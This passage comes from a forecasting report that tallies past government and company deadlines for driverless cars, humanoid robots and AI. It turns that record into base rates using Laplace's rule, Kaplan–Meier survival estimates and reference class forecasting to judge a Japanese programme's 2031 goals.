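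"In step with the world" is harder to judge. A Chinese official could cite face recognition in 2020 and excellent open-weight language models in 2025. An American critic could reply that the best models in both years came from the United States and that China depended on foreign chips. Both would be right, because the plan included no test for the goal. It seems best to leave these goals uncoded, as with Real World Computing.

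Experts wrote a technical roadmap to accompany Made in China 2025, the country's 2015 industrial plan. It set targets for Chinese brands to have half of the home market for industrial robots in 2020 and 70% in 2025. Their share was less than a third in 2020 and about 57% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. China far exceeded its target for the number of robots used in its factories, whoever made them. A five-year plan from 2016 set that target at 150 robots per 10,000 factory workers by 2020, and the federation counted 246.

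The industry ministry's 2023 guidance on humanoid robots called for mass production, two or three companies with global influence, and breakthroughs in the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" and limbs by 2025. Chinese companies built thousands of humanoids in 2025, more than companies in any other country, so the mass production goal can fairly be marked "met", although the ministry gave no number. It is unclear what counts as a breakthrough in a robot's brain. In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar, which suggests that production had outpaced demand.

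One Chinese target did require a new ability. A 2020 strategy for smart vehicles called for highly automated cars to be on the market "in specific environments" by 2025. By 2022, robotaxis with nobody at the wheel were carrying paying passengers in parts of Wuhan. The limit to specific environments made the target much easier to meet, since a company could choose a district with wide roads and good maps. The strategy also called for large-scale production of Level 3 cars by 2025. Regulators approved the first two models in December 2025, for limited stretches of road.

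### Quantity against capability

The table uses the codes from the programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, with one addition. "Postponed" means the date passed without the promised result and the government set a later one. The races have their own category because DARPA offered a prize for a result but never promised that anyone would win it.

| Country | Target | Due | Result | Kind | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
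| US | One third of FCS combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Pentagon cancelled FCS in 2009 | Quantity | Dropped |
| US | Desert race in under 10 hours | March 2004 | No finisher until 2005 | Contest | Met late |
| US | Second desert race in under 10 hours | October 2005 | Four finished in time, a fifth overnight | Contest | Met |
| US | Race in simulated town traffic | November 2007 | Six of 11 finished | Contest | Met |
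| UK | Fully self-driving cars on the road | 2021 | None in public use; full law planned for late 2027 | Capability | Postponed |
| Japan | Industrial robot market of 1.2 trillion yen | 2020 | Orders below 1 trillion yen | Quantity | Met in part |
| Japan | Service robot market of 1.2 trillion yen | 2020 | Depends on what counts as a robot | Quantity | Not coded |
| Japan | Driverless services in about 50 places | Fiscal 2025 | Around ten with a year left | Quantity | Met in part |
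| South Korea | Level 3 cars on sale | 2020 | Standards ready, no Korean car | Capability | Postponed |
| South Korea | Level 4 buses and shuttles | 2025 | Buses running with safety operators | Capability | Met in part |
| China | AI in step with the world's best, then partly ahead | 2020 and 2025 | Disputed, as the plan named no test | Capability | Not coded |
| China | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | 2020 | About 150 to 300 billion | Quantity | Met |
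| China | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | 2025 | Nearly 580 billion by 2023 | Quantity | Met |
| China | 150 robots per 10,000 factory workers | 2020 | 246 | Quantity | Met |
| China | Half the home robot market for Chinese brands | 2020 | Under a third; about 57% in 2024 | Quantity | Met late |
| China | 70% of the home robot market for Chinese brands | 2025 | About 57% in 2024 | Quantity | Met in part |
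| China | Mass production of humanoid robots | 2025 | Thousands built | Quantity | Met |
| China | Large-scale production of Level 3 cars | 2025 | Two models approved for limited roads | Capability | Met in part |
| China | Level 4 cars on the market in specific environments | 2025 | Robotaxis in parts of Wuhan from 2022 | Capability | Met |

Governments met four of the nine coded quantity targets on time and one of the five capability targets. Quantity targets were met more often, as expected, but the four that were met are all Chinese, and they mostly measure money or machines that factories could already use. The American fleet and Japan's fifty services were also quantity targets, and they failed because each unit had to work without a person in it.

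It may therefore be more useful to separate targets that need machines to work without people in a new setting from those that don't. Governments met one of the seven targets that did and four of the seven that didn't. A division chosen after seeing the results deserves some suspicion, and reclassifying one or two cases would change the fractions a lot. Still, it fits Japan's plans for 2030 rather well, since only the strong version of the 2030 question needs robots that work unaided.

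## Collecting the record of company dates for driverless cars and humanoid robots

In August 2013, four years before the British government set a date for self-driving cars, Nissan said it would have several models ready by 2020. Over the next six years, Ford, General Motors (GM), Tesla and Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) announced target dates between 2017 and 2021.

Companies missed nearly all of these dates. But in October 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. The dates were therefore correct as a forecast that at least one company would manage it by 2021, though they probably misled anyone relying on a particular company. For the same reason, the 2030 questions have separate versions for Noetra and for the world.

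### Los Angeles to New York without a touch

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, set a goal for a Tesla to drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch, including the charging", as Inverse reported. The next spring he still expected the drive "in November or December of this year", according to BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself*. Tesla did not make the drive in 2017.

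A private team completed a drive from Los Angeles to New York in a self-driving Tesla Model S on 22 January 2026. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the 3,081-mile trip took 58 hours and 22 minutes, some of it in snow. The car did all the driving except for one moment when its owner, Alex Roy, accidentally touched the wheel. Another owner had crossed the country a few weeks earlier without intervening at all, but he finished in South Carolina. Tesla celebrates that trip in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026).

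A strict judge could still say the promise wasn't met, because of the accidental touch and because a Model S can't plug in its own charging cable. On a more generous reading, Roy's trip satisfies the original wording eight years and three weeks late. Musk had allowed about 14 months, and it took 111. People also sat in the car ready to take over, so the drive showed much less than a driverless taxi shows every day.

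### A million robotaxis

In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He meant mostly customers' cars, which new software would turn into taxis. Owners could rent them out through an app and give Tesla 25 to 30% of the revenue, as CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* explains. By the end of 2020, none of the cars Tesla had sold could work as a taxi without a driver.

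Tesla's taxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars. Musk had said in January 2025 that there would be nobody in them, but each carried an employee who could stop it. The first rides without an employee on board followed in January 2026. By August, the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla was therefore seven months late if measured by the first such rides, or fourteen if measured by the whole fleet, a much shorter delay than for the drive to New York.

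Tesla's unsupervised total has since grown fast, from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in December 2026, about 0.13% of a million vehicles almost six years after the deadline.

Musk met one deadline. In October 2024 he said that the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, would be in production before 2027, and it now carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. He also said that month that he aimed to make at least two million Cybercabs a year, but he did not tie that goal to the same deadline.

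### Ford, General Motors and Nissan

In August 2016 Ford promised to build large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals for a ride service in 2021. Its chief executive admitted in 2019 that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Ford postponed the launch to 2022. In October 2022 it withdrew its support from Argo AI, the company developing the software, and Argo AI closed.

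GM told investors in 2017 that it would launch a commercial robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch in the summer of 2019 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about two and a half years after the deadline. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. A forecaster who tracked only whether Cruise launched would have recorded a late success and missed that the service didn't last.

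Nissan's plan is the most useful to a forecaster because it set dates for separate steps. Its cars were to steer themselves within one motorway lane in 2016, change lanes in 2018 and cross city junctions in 2020. The first step arrived on time in a Japanese minivan. The second went on sale in September 2019, about nine months late, and the driver still had to watch the road. The third has not reached customers, so the first result was a poor guide to the last. Nissan now plans a driverless ride service in Japan for fiscal 2027.

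### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo missed its dates too. It said it would open a driverless taxi service in 2018, but the service it launched that December had safety drivers. Its driverless service began in October 2020, 21 months after the deadline.

In a second promise, Waymo and Jaguar announced in 2018 that they would build up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, enough for a potential million trips a day. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 3.90 million miles a week without a driver, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In California they drove about 6.7 miles per ride that quarter, including miles driven without passengers. If the ratio was similar elsewhere, Waymo gave roughly 83,000 rides a day, or 8% of a million.

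The service is nevertheless large. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo spoke of adding more than 20 cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. It had added about nine by October, so it will probably fall short. The exact count depends on when a city counts as open. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) records launches in Tampa and San Diego on 1 September, but according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), rides there were not available to everyone until 14 October.

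California's regulator publishes better data than most companies do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million Waymo rides in the state in September, the most in any month so far. Between July and September, the cars stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides. Even if each stop had interrupted a different ride, 96% of rides would have needed no help. That is far above the 75% required of robots in unfamiliar workplaces under the strong version of the 2030 question, but Waymo's cars work in areas that the company chose and mapped before opening service.

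Even so, progress was uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third. Waymo is also not yet profitable. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Four companies' promises came true between seven months and eight years late. These delays are a poor guide to how long a late promise usually takes, because they leave out Ford's car, Nissan's city driving and the million robotaxis, which have no completion date.

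### Humanoids built and humanoids at work

Tesla promised a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, for 2022 and showed one that September. In January 2025 Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand robots that year and have them doing useful work by December. In March he told employees to hope for about 5,000 that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Press reports later put 2025 output in the hundreds.

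Tesla was further behind on putting Optimus to work than on producing it. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla's factories were not using Optimus "in a material way" and that he expected no significant production until about the end of the year. The deadline for the target of 50,000 is still a few weeks away, but by his own account the target was already out of reach in January.

UBTech, a Chinese maker, planned to deliver 500 industrial humanoids in 2025 and delivered more. Fewer were working in factories, because several of its biggest orders came from centres where people steer robots to record training data. These are real sales and may well speed up progress, but a robot steered by a person does not replace a worker. A UBTech executive said in early 2026 that its robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at some tasks, such as stacking boxes. The strong version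 of the 2030 question requires at least half a worker's speed, so most of these robots would fail it.

Another Chinese company, Unitree, shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, many to laboratories and universities, where researchers buy a robot to find out what it can do.

The American company Agility Robotics has a better record on paid work, though its numbers are much smaller. In 2023 it said the first customers would receive its Digit robot in 2024. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO signed a contract to pay for Digits at a warehouse in Georgia, where they carry plastic crates to a conveyor belt. By November 2025 they had moved more than 100,000 crates, about 200 a day on average. The robots worked in an area kept clear of people, which makes the job easier and safer.

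1X is the clearest case for homes, the hardest setting. In March 2025, the Norwegian-American company said it would test its NEO robot in at least a few hundred homes by the end of that year. In October it opened orders at $20,000 per robot, with the first deliveries due in 2026. When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, a 1X employee can operate it remotely through its cameras, if the owner agrees.

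So a headline about thousands of humanoids could describe robots in boxes, robots that people are operating, or robots doing useful work. Of these companies, only Agility had a date for useful work and met it, though it had promised customers only delivery, not a particular amount of work. A forecaster should write down which number to use before the date arrives, because the company will announce the largest.

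### OpenAI's research intern

For comparison, in October 2025 OpenAI set dates for two goals that don't involve robots. It aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added that "we may totally fail at this goal", a warning that carmakers' announcements rarely include.

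OpenAI met the first date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. The agents' success rates had generally risen since January on both easy and hard tasks.

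People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That level of supervision fits the word "intern" well enough, but Altman's announcement had not defined the word, and OpenAI defined it when it reported the result. Altman had also said that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which the September account does not address.

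A digital goal like this one is easier to meet on time. OpenAI could test an improved agent on its own staff the same day, without building a factory, licensing a vehicle or waiting for a customer to rearrange a warehouse. It had also set the goal only eleven months ahead. Noetra's first model, due by March 2027, is a similar promise. Waymo and 1X are closer comparisons for a robot that works in a stranger's kitchen.

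### How a company's date differs from a state's

A minister can use an early date to defend a budget, and a company can use one to raise its share price, recruit engineers or sell a product before it exists. Tesla began taking money for "Full Self-Driving" in the same month that Musk promised the drive to New York. His pay now depends partly on having a million robotaxis in operation, a target he had set before. This gives him a stronger reason to reach the number, and also to argue for a generous way of counting.

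The penalty for being wrong is small in both cases. American law protects companies from many shareholder lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts come with adequate warnings about what could go wrong. But a company that keeps missing its dates can run out of money, or its owner can lose patience, as Ford and GM did. This helps explain why companies drop promises outright when a ministry might set a new date for the same plan.

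Companies can also revise their targets faster. Musk can replace a production target in one sentence on a call with investors, whereas NEDO has to take a new target through its committees. Quick revision can help a forecaster, since Musk's remarks of January 2026 were more informative about Optimus than the old target. But someone has to keep a copy of the original wording, because the company has no duty to repeat it.

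Companies choose most of what they disclose. Musk declared victory over Waymo in Austin after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 unsupervised miles there in a week, against Waymo's 406,000. Lambert points out that Tesla's figure was from its best week in October, while Waymo's was a weekly average for April to June, and that Waymo drove about seven times as far nationally. In December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether they included supervised ones. They probably did, because Tesla had only about a million unsupervised miles in early September, and its best week by mid-October added 558,000.

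Selective disclosure is much less of a problem where a regulator requires figures. California publishes data on rides, collisions and requests for remote help, including figures that reflect badly on Waymo. No regulator publishes anything similar for humanoids in warehouses. Noetra is a company working to deadlines set by the state, so its disclosure could be closer to that for driverless cars, provided that METI publishes the results of its reviews in enough detail.

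### Coding the companies' promises

The codes below are the same as for the state programmes, with "not yet due" for dates at the end of 2026. If a company named only a year, the deadline is 31 December of that year. The list over-represents famous promises, and a missed promise by Musk is more likely to become famous than a modest one that a supplier quietly kept, so the list probably makes companies look somewhat worse than they are.

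| Company | Promise | Due | Result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 2017 | Private team in January 2026, with one accidental touch | Met late |
| Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None; about 1,300 in December 2026 | Postponed |
| Tesla | Paid rides in Austin with no employee aboard | June 2025 | First such rides in January 2026 | Met late |
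| Tesla | Cybercab in production | 2026 | Carrying passengers in two cities | Met |
| Ford | Car without a steering wheel in a ride service | 2021 | Argo AI closed in 2022 | Dropped |
| GM | Commercial robotaxi service | 2019 | Paid driverless rides from June 2022; funding ended in 2024 | Met late |
| Nissan | Steering within one motorway lane | 2016 | On sale in 2016 | Met |
| Nissan | Changing lanes on motorways | 2018 | On sale in September 2019 | Met late |
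| Nissan | Crossing city junctions | 2020 | Not on sale; driverless service planned for fiscal 2027 | Postponed |
| Waymo | Driverless taxis for the public | 2018 | Safety drivers until October 2020 | Met late |
| Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, for a million trips a day | 2022 | Far fewer; roughly 83,000 trips a day in mid-2026 | Met in part |
| Waymo | More than 20 additional cities | 2026 | About nine by late October | Not yet due |
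| Tesla | Optimus prototype | 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | Met |
| Tesla | About 5,000 Optimus robots | 2025 | Hundreds, with little useful work | Met in part |
| Tesla | About 50,000 Optimus robots | 2026 | No significant output expected before the end of the year | Not yet due |
| UBTech | 500 industrial humanoids delivered | 2025 | More than 500, many for data collection | Met |
| Agility | Digit with its first customers | 2024 | Paid warehouse work from June 2024 | Met |
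| 1X | NEO on trial in a few hundred homes | 2025 | First deliveries moved to 2026 | Postponed |
| OpenAI | Automated AI research intern | September 2026 | In use, under human direction | Met |

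## Turning the record into a base rate

The three tables of past promises have 50 rows, but eight can't be counted in a base rate. Three are DARPA races for which nobody promised a winner, two are company targets that aren't due yet, and three are goals too vague to code. Governments and companies met 12 of the other 42 milestones on time, or 29%. That figure is a poor guide to Japan's plan because the 42 milestones range from targets for the size of China's AI industry to putting a robot in a home kitchen.

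### Rules for counting

Each case is one promised result with one date, so a programme with seven dated targets counts as seven cases. A promise that somebody keeps repeating counts as one case. The repetition rule matters most for Musk, who predicted some form of full self-driving every year from 2015 to 2025. Counting each year's prediction separately would add ten misses, which would lower the base rate a lot and add hardly any information.

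The original wording defines the target. Congress wanted a third of operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. RS JPO, the military's office for ground robots, still hoped to lead the work on this goal in 2012, but its *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012) describes the goal as a third of "all ground systems", a much larger group. A forecaster who started from the addendum would code the wrong target.

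Only the code "met" counts as a success. "Met in part" counts as a miss, and so does a result that somebody else achieved later, such as playing Go at first-dan level.

The milestones fall into four types:

- **Quantity:** an amount of sales, production or market share.
- **Hardware:** a machine that exists or reaches a certain speed.
- **Laboratory capability:** a new ability that the developer shows in its own tests or uses itself.
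- **Deployed capability:** a new ability in ordinary use by customers, soldiers or the public.

A few cases could be classified either way. The earlier table listed the American unmanned fleet and Japan's fifty driverless services as quantities, but here they count as deployed capabilities because each vehicle has to work without a driver. Tesla's drive from Los Angeles to New York counts as a laboratory capability because Musk promised a single demonstration.

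| Type | Cases | Met | Met late | Met in part | Postponed | Dropped | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 55% | 30–78% |
| Hardware | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 34–92% |
| Laboratory capability | 11 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 15% | 3–34% |
| Deployed capability | 18 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 20% | 8–36% |
| All | 42 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 30% | 19–41% |

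### From a count to a probability

The estimates come from a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for small samples. If k of n past cases were successes, the probability that the next one succeeds is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For deployed capabilities this gives (3 + 1) / (18 + 2), or 20%, slightly more than the raw share of 3 in 18.

The formula depends on a prior, which is what the forecaster believes before looking at any cases. Laplace's prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the true rate is p, the probability of a record with k successes and n − k failures is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Weighting each possible rate by this probability and averaging gives (k + 1) / (n + 2), which is the success rate the record would show with one extra success and one extra failure. The estimate is 50% with no cases and one in six after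 four failures and no successes, which is more sensible than zero.

The same weights give a 90% range of 8% to 36% for deployed capabilities and 34% to 92% for hardware. The hardware range is so wide that its four cases provide very little information.

Starting at 50% favours the roadmaps, but with 18 cases the starting point makes little difference. A sceptic who started at 25%, also weighted as two imaginary cases, would reach 17.5% instead of 20%.

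The strong version of the 2030 question, about robots in five unfamiliar workplaces, belongs with the deployed capabilities. The middle version, about benchmark scores, is closest to the laboratory capabilities. The weak version only requires Noetra to release a model with the right label, so it is probably closest to the four hardware milestones.

### When a late result is good enough

A warehouse owner may not mind if robots come a year late. Counting delays of up to a year as successes adds two deployed capabilities, Nissan's lane changes and Tesla's rides in Austin with no employee aboard, and raises the estimate to 6/20, or 30%. South Korea's Level 4 buses, China's Level 3 cars, Japan's fifty services and 1X's home trials were due less than a year ago, and each one that arrives within its extra year will add five percentage points.

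The length of the delay is harder to predict. The four late deployed capabilities arrived 7, 9, 21 and 30 months behind schedule, an average of about 17. But that average leaves out the eleven that haven't arrived, some of which are almost six years overdue.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each case for as long as it was observed. For each length of delay at which a milestone was completed, the forecaster counts the milestones that were still open just before that point and calculates the share that stayed open. The forecaster then multiplies these shares together.

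| Delay | Still open and under observation | Completed | Share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| 7 months | 15 | 1 | 78% |
| 9 months | 13 | 1 | 72% |
| 21 months | 9 | 1 | 64% |
| 30 months | 8 | 1 | 56% |

At nine months, for example, only 13 cases are left, because Japan's fifty services were due eight months ago and their status at nine months isn't known yet. One of the 13 was complete by then, so the share still unmet falls from 78% to 78% × 12/13, or 72%. The American fleet and Ford's car stay in the count throughout as promises that will never be met, because removing them would assume that an abandoned project has the same prospects as a live one.

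By this method, 28% of such promises come true within a year of the deadline, 36% within two years and 44% within three. The median delay can't be calculated yet, because more than half of the promises are still unmet when the record ends. A summary of "17 months late" would be far too optimistic for anyone planning around March 2031.

Another approach is to divide the time a project took by the time its managers planned. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) describes a study of software projects in which this ratio followed a lognormal distribution. In such a distribution, most projects run somewhat over and a few run far over. Tesla's cross-country drive, which took 111 months instead of the planned 14, has a ratio of about 8, which is far out in the tail.

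### Large projects and reference class forecasting

Forty-two cases are few, so it helps to compare them with larger collections. The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has built one of the biggest, which he uses for a method called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that might delay the project.

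The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known the base rate all along but hadn't thought of using it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

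Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, and 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% kept to both and delivered the promised benefits.

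The share of projects that finished on time must be higher than 8.5%, because these figures count a project that finished on time but overspent as a failure. They are also a poor guide to Noetra's chances because they include dams, railways and Olympic Games. A half-built bridge can't open on the promised day, but Noetra can release whatever model it has on 31 March 2031. An AI programme can nearly always keep its date by delivering something worse. The 0.5% is more relevant because it shows how rarely a finished project also brings the outcome that justified it.

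Government computer projects are a closer match. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 of them, with an average budget of $130 million and an average length of 35 months. The typical project took 24% longer than planned. But 18% were extreme cases that overspent by more than a quarter, and the typical project in that group took 41% longer than planned. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 projects and found that one in six was an outlier. These outliers overran their schedules by almost 70% on average.

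A 24% overrun on FRONTia's five years would move the end from March 2031 to about June 2032, and a 70% overrun would move it to the autumn of 2034. These figures are better than those from the company and state records, probably because the type of work differs. A tax office that orders a payroll system knows that somebody can build one. Nobody has yet shown that a robot can do ordinary tasks in any workplace it enters, so Noetra's programme could also fail because the technology proves impossible to build in time, which seldom happens to a payroll project.

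### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Other researchers have checked technology forecasts, which are closer in subject to the Japanese plan. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly government or United Nations reports, and could check 435 of them. Each forecast was for at least ten years ahead. She counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 could be met any time from 1997 to 2003. By this rule, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded.

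For a promise made in spring 2026 for March 2031, the rule, unlike a deadline, would accept a result up to 18 months late and reject one that came two years early. So 37% can't simply replace the 20% for deployed capabilities, though it is a reason to doubt any estimate close to zero.

Mullins also found that forecasts extending measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts based on expert opinion. All the expert forecasts came from a single document, so the gap may reflect that document as much as expert forecasting in general.

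An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), applied the same 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts and found that forecasts for shorter periods did better. A later paper by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory gives the study's success rates as 38 to 39% for periods of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Japan's date is five years away, so the higher figure applies. The study also found that experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting *when*. An expert may therefore be right that robots will one day handle any cup, but unreliable on whether they will do so by 2031.

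The most encouraging results come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information handling averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for vehicles, weapons and protection.

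Their rules explain much of the difference from the other studies. A forecast counted as entirely true if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, or if somebody sold the technology or used it experimentally. One of the 81 forecasts was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and seven of the nine experts who scored it called it entirely true. Yet over the same period the US Army missed its target for unmanned vehicles by a wide margin. These results are consistent because a single working scout was enough to make the forecast true but would have contributed almost nothing to the Army's target. The 0.76 is therefore much more relevant to whether *anyone* will have shown physical AI by 2031 than to whether Noetra will deliver it.

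Counting each milestone in the table that was "met in part" as half a success would raise the overall success rate from 29% to 44%.

### Weaknesses in the count

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was unimpressed by the whole field of long-range forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he observes that believers list a few forecasts that came true, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. The count here is open to the same complaint, since famous failures are easier to find than promises kept with little publicity. If the search missed five deployed capabilities that arrived on time, the estimate should be 9 / 25, or 36%, instead of 20%. The best remedy is Mullins's method of choosing the documents first and then coding every dated claim in them, including the dull ones.

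The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. Some organisations made several of the promises, but this has little effect. Averaging within each of the 12 governments and companies first gives a success rate of 15% for deployed capabilities, close to the raw 17%. A more serious problem is that 16 of the 18 cases are about self-driving vehicles and so depend on the same technology. If driving software had matured three years earlier, several misses would have become successes together. The range should therefore be wider than 8 to 36%, and the base rate is mostly one for driverless vehicles. Robots in workplaces may do better, because mistakes such as dropping a box rarely kill anyone, or worse, because workplaces differ from each other more than roads do.

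The three goals too vague to code have little effect on the overall estimate, which would be 34% if all three had been met and 28% if all three had been missed. Counting all 13 partly met milestones as successes would double the estimate to 59%. The forecaster should instead count them as misses, because the question is just as strict. Its strong version requires 750 successes in 1,000 attempts, so 700 would be a "no".

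But forecasts need strict wording before they can be scored, and old ones often lack it. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

### Whether the old cases still apply

A reader who has followed AI since 2023 may reasonably object that a truck driving slowly along a road in 1985 is no guide to AI in 2031. The Fifth Generation project failed at translation and dictation, and software now does both cheaply. The best score on Physics-IQ, a test of physical understanding, doubled between 2025 and June 2026. The record of meeting milestones has also improved. Of the 28 milestones due before 2023, five were met on time, which gives an estimate of 20%. Of the 14 due since then, seven were met, which gives 50%.

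Much of that improvement comes from a change in what people promised. Seven of the 14 recent milestones are about sales, production, new hardware, or software for a developer's own staff, and five of those were met. The other seven are deployed capabilities, and only two were met: robotaxis in parts of Wuhan and Agility's robots in a warehouse. The robotaxis were already running in 2022, so they didn't depend on the advances since 2023, and Agility's robots worked in an area kept clear of people. The estimated success rate for recent deployed capabilities is 33%, compared with 15% for earlier ones. With so few recent cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

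This fits the view that AI advances more slowly in the physical world than on screens. OpenAI delivered its research intern on time, while Tesla and 1X fell behind schedule with their robots. The pattern also predates current AI. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts made in 1967 about computers and communication were correct by 2000, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and couldn't explain why. Robots that run on software may eventually advance at something closer to software's pace.

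A claim that a project is unlike anything before it is also a reason for caution. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that computer projects were three times as likely to become extreme cases if the people involved called them unique. The description may not have caused the trouble, since novel projects may simply be harder. But either explanation is a reason to worry about a programme whose supporters say the past doesn't apply to it.

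For deployed capabilities, a reasonable compromise is to count each milestone due before 2023 as half a case. That gives 2.5 successes in 12.5 cases and an estimate of 24%, compared with 20% if all cases count equally and 33% if the older ones are ignored. The weighting changes the estimate, but under all three options a milestone is more likely to be missed than met.

Of the 11 cases involving laboratory capabilities, nine come from the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes, and only OpenAI's intern was due after 2022. The estimate is 15% with the old cases and 67% without them, and the 67% is based on a single success. The record is therefore almost no help with the middle version of the 2030 question, and a forecaster has to rely mainly on how fast the models are improving.

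## Finding where a plan can slip

The base rate of roughly 24% for deployed capabilities already reflects the usual causes of delay. A forecaster who lowers her estimate because Noetra may have trouble hiring has probably counted the problem twice, since carmakers and armies had trouble hiring too. A cause of delay should change the estimate only if the plan is more exposed to it, or less, than the past cases were. The causes are also worth knowing because most produce visible signs well before March 2031.

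### Twenty steps at 95%

To clear a table, a robot has to find a cup, reach for it, close its fingers, lift, turn and so on. Suppose the job has twenty steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. Suppose also that one failed step ruins the job, and that failures are independent, so one step's result doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance of finishing is then

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

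The robot fails at almost two jobs in three, even though someone who watched a single step would think it nearly perfect. Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

| Success per step | Success on a twenty-step job | Longest job with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | About 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | About 69 steps |
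| 99.9% | 98% | About 690 steps |

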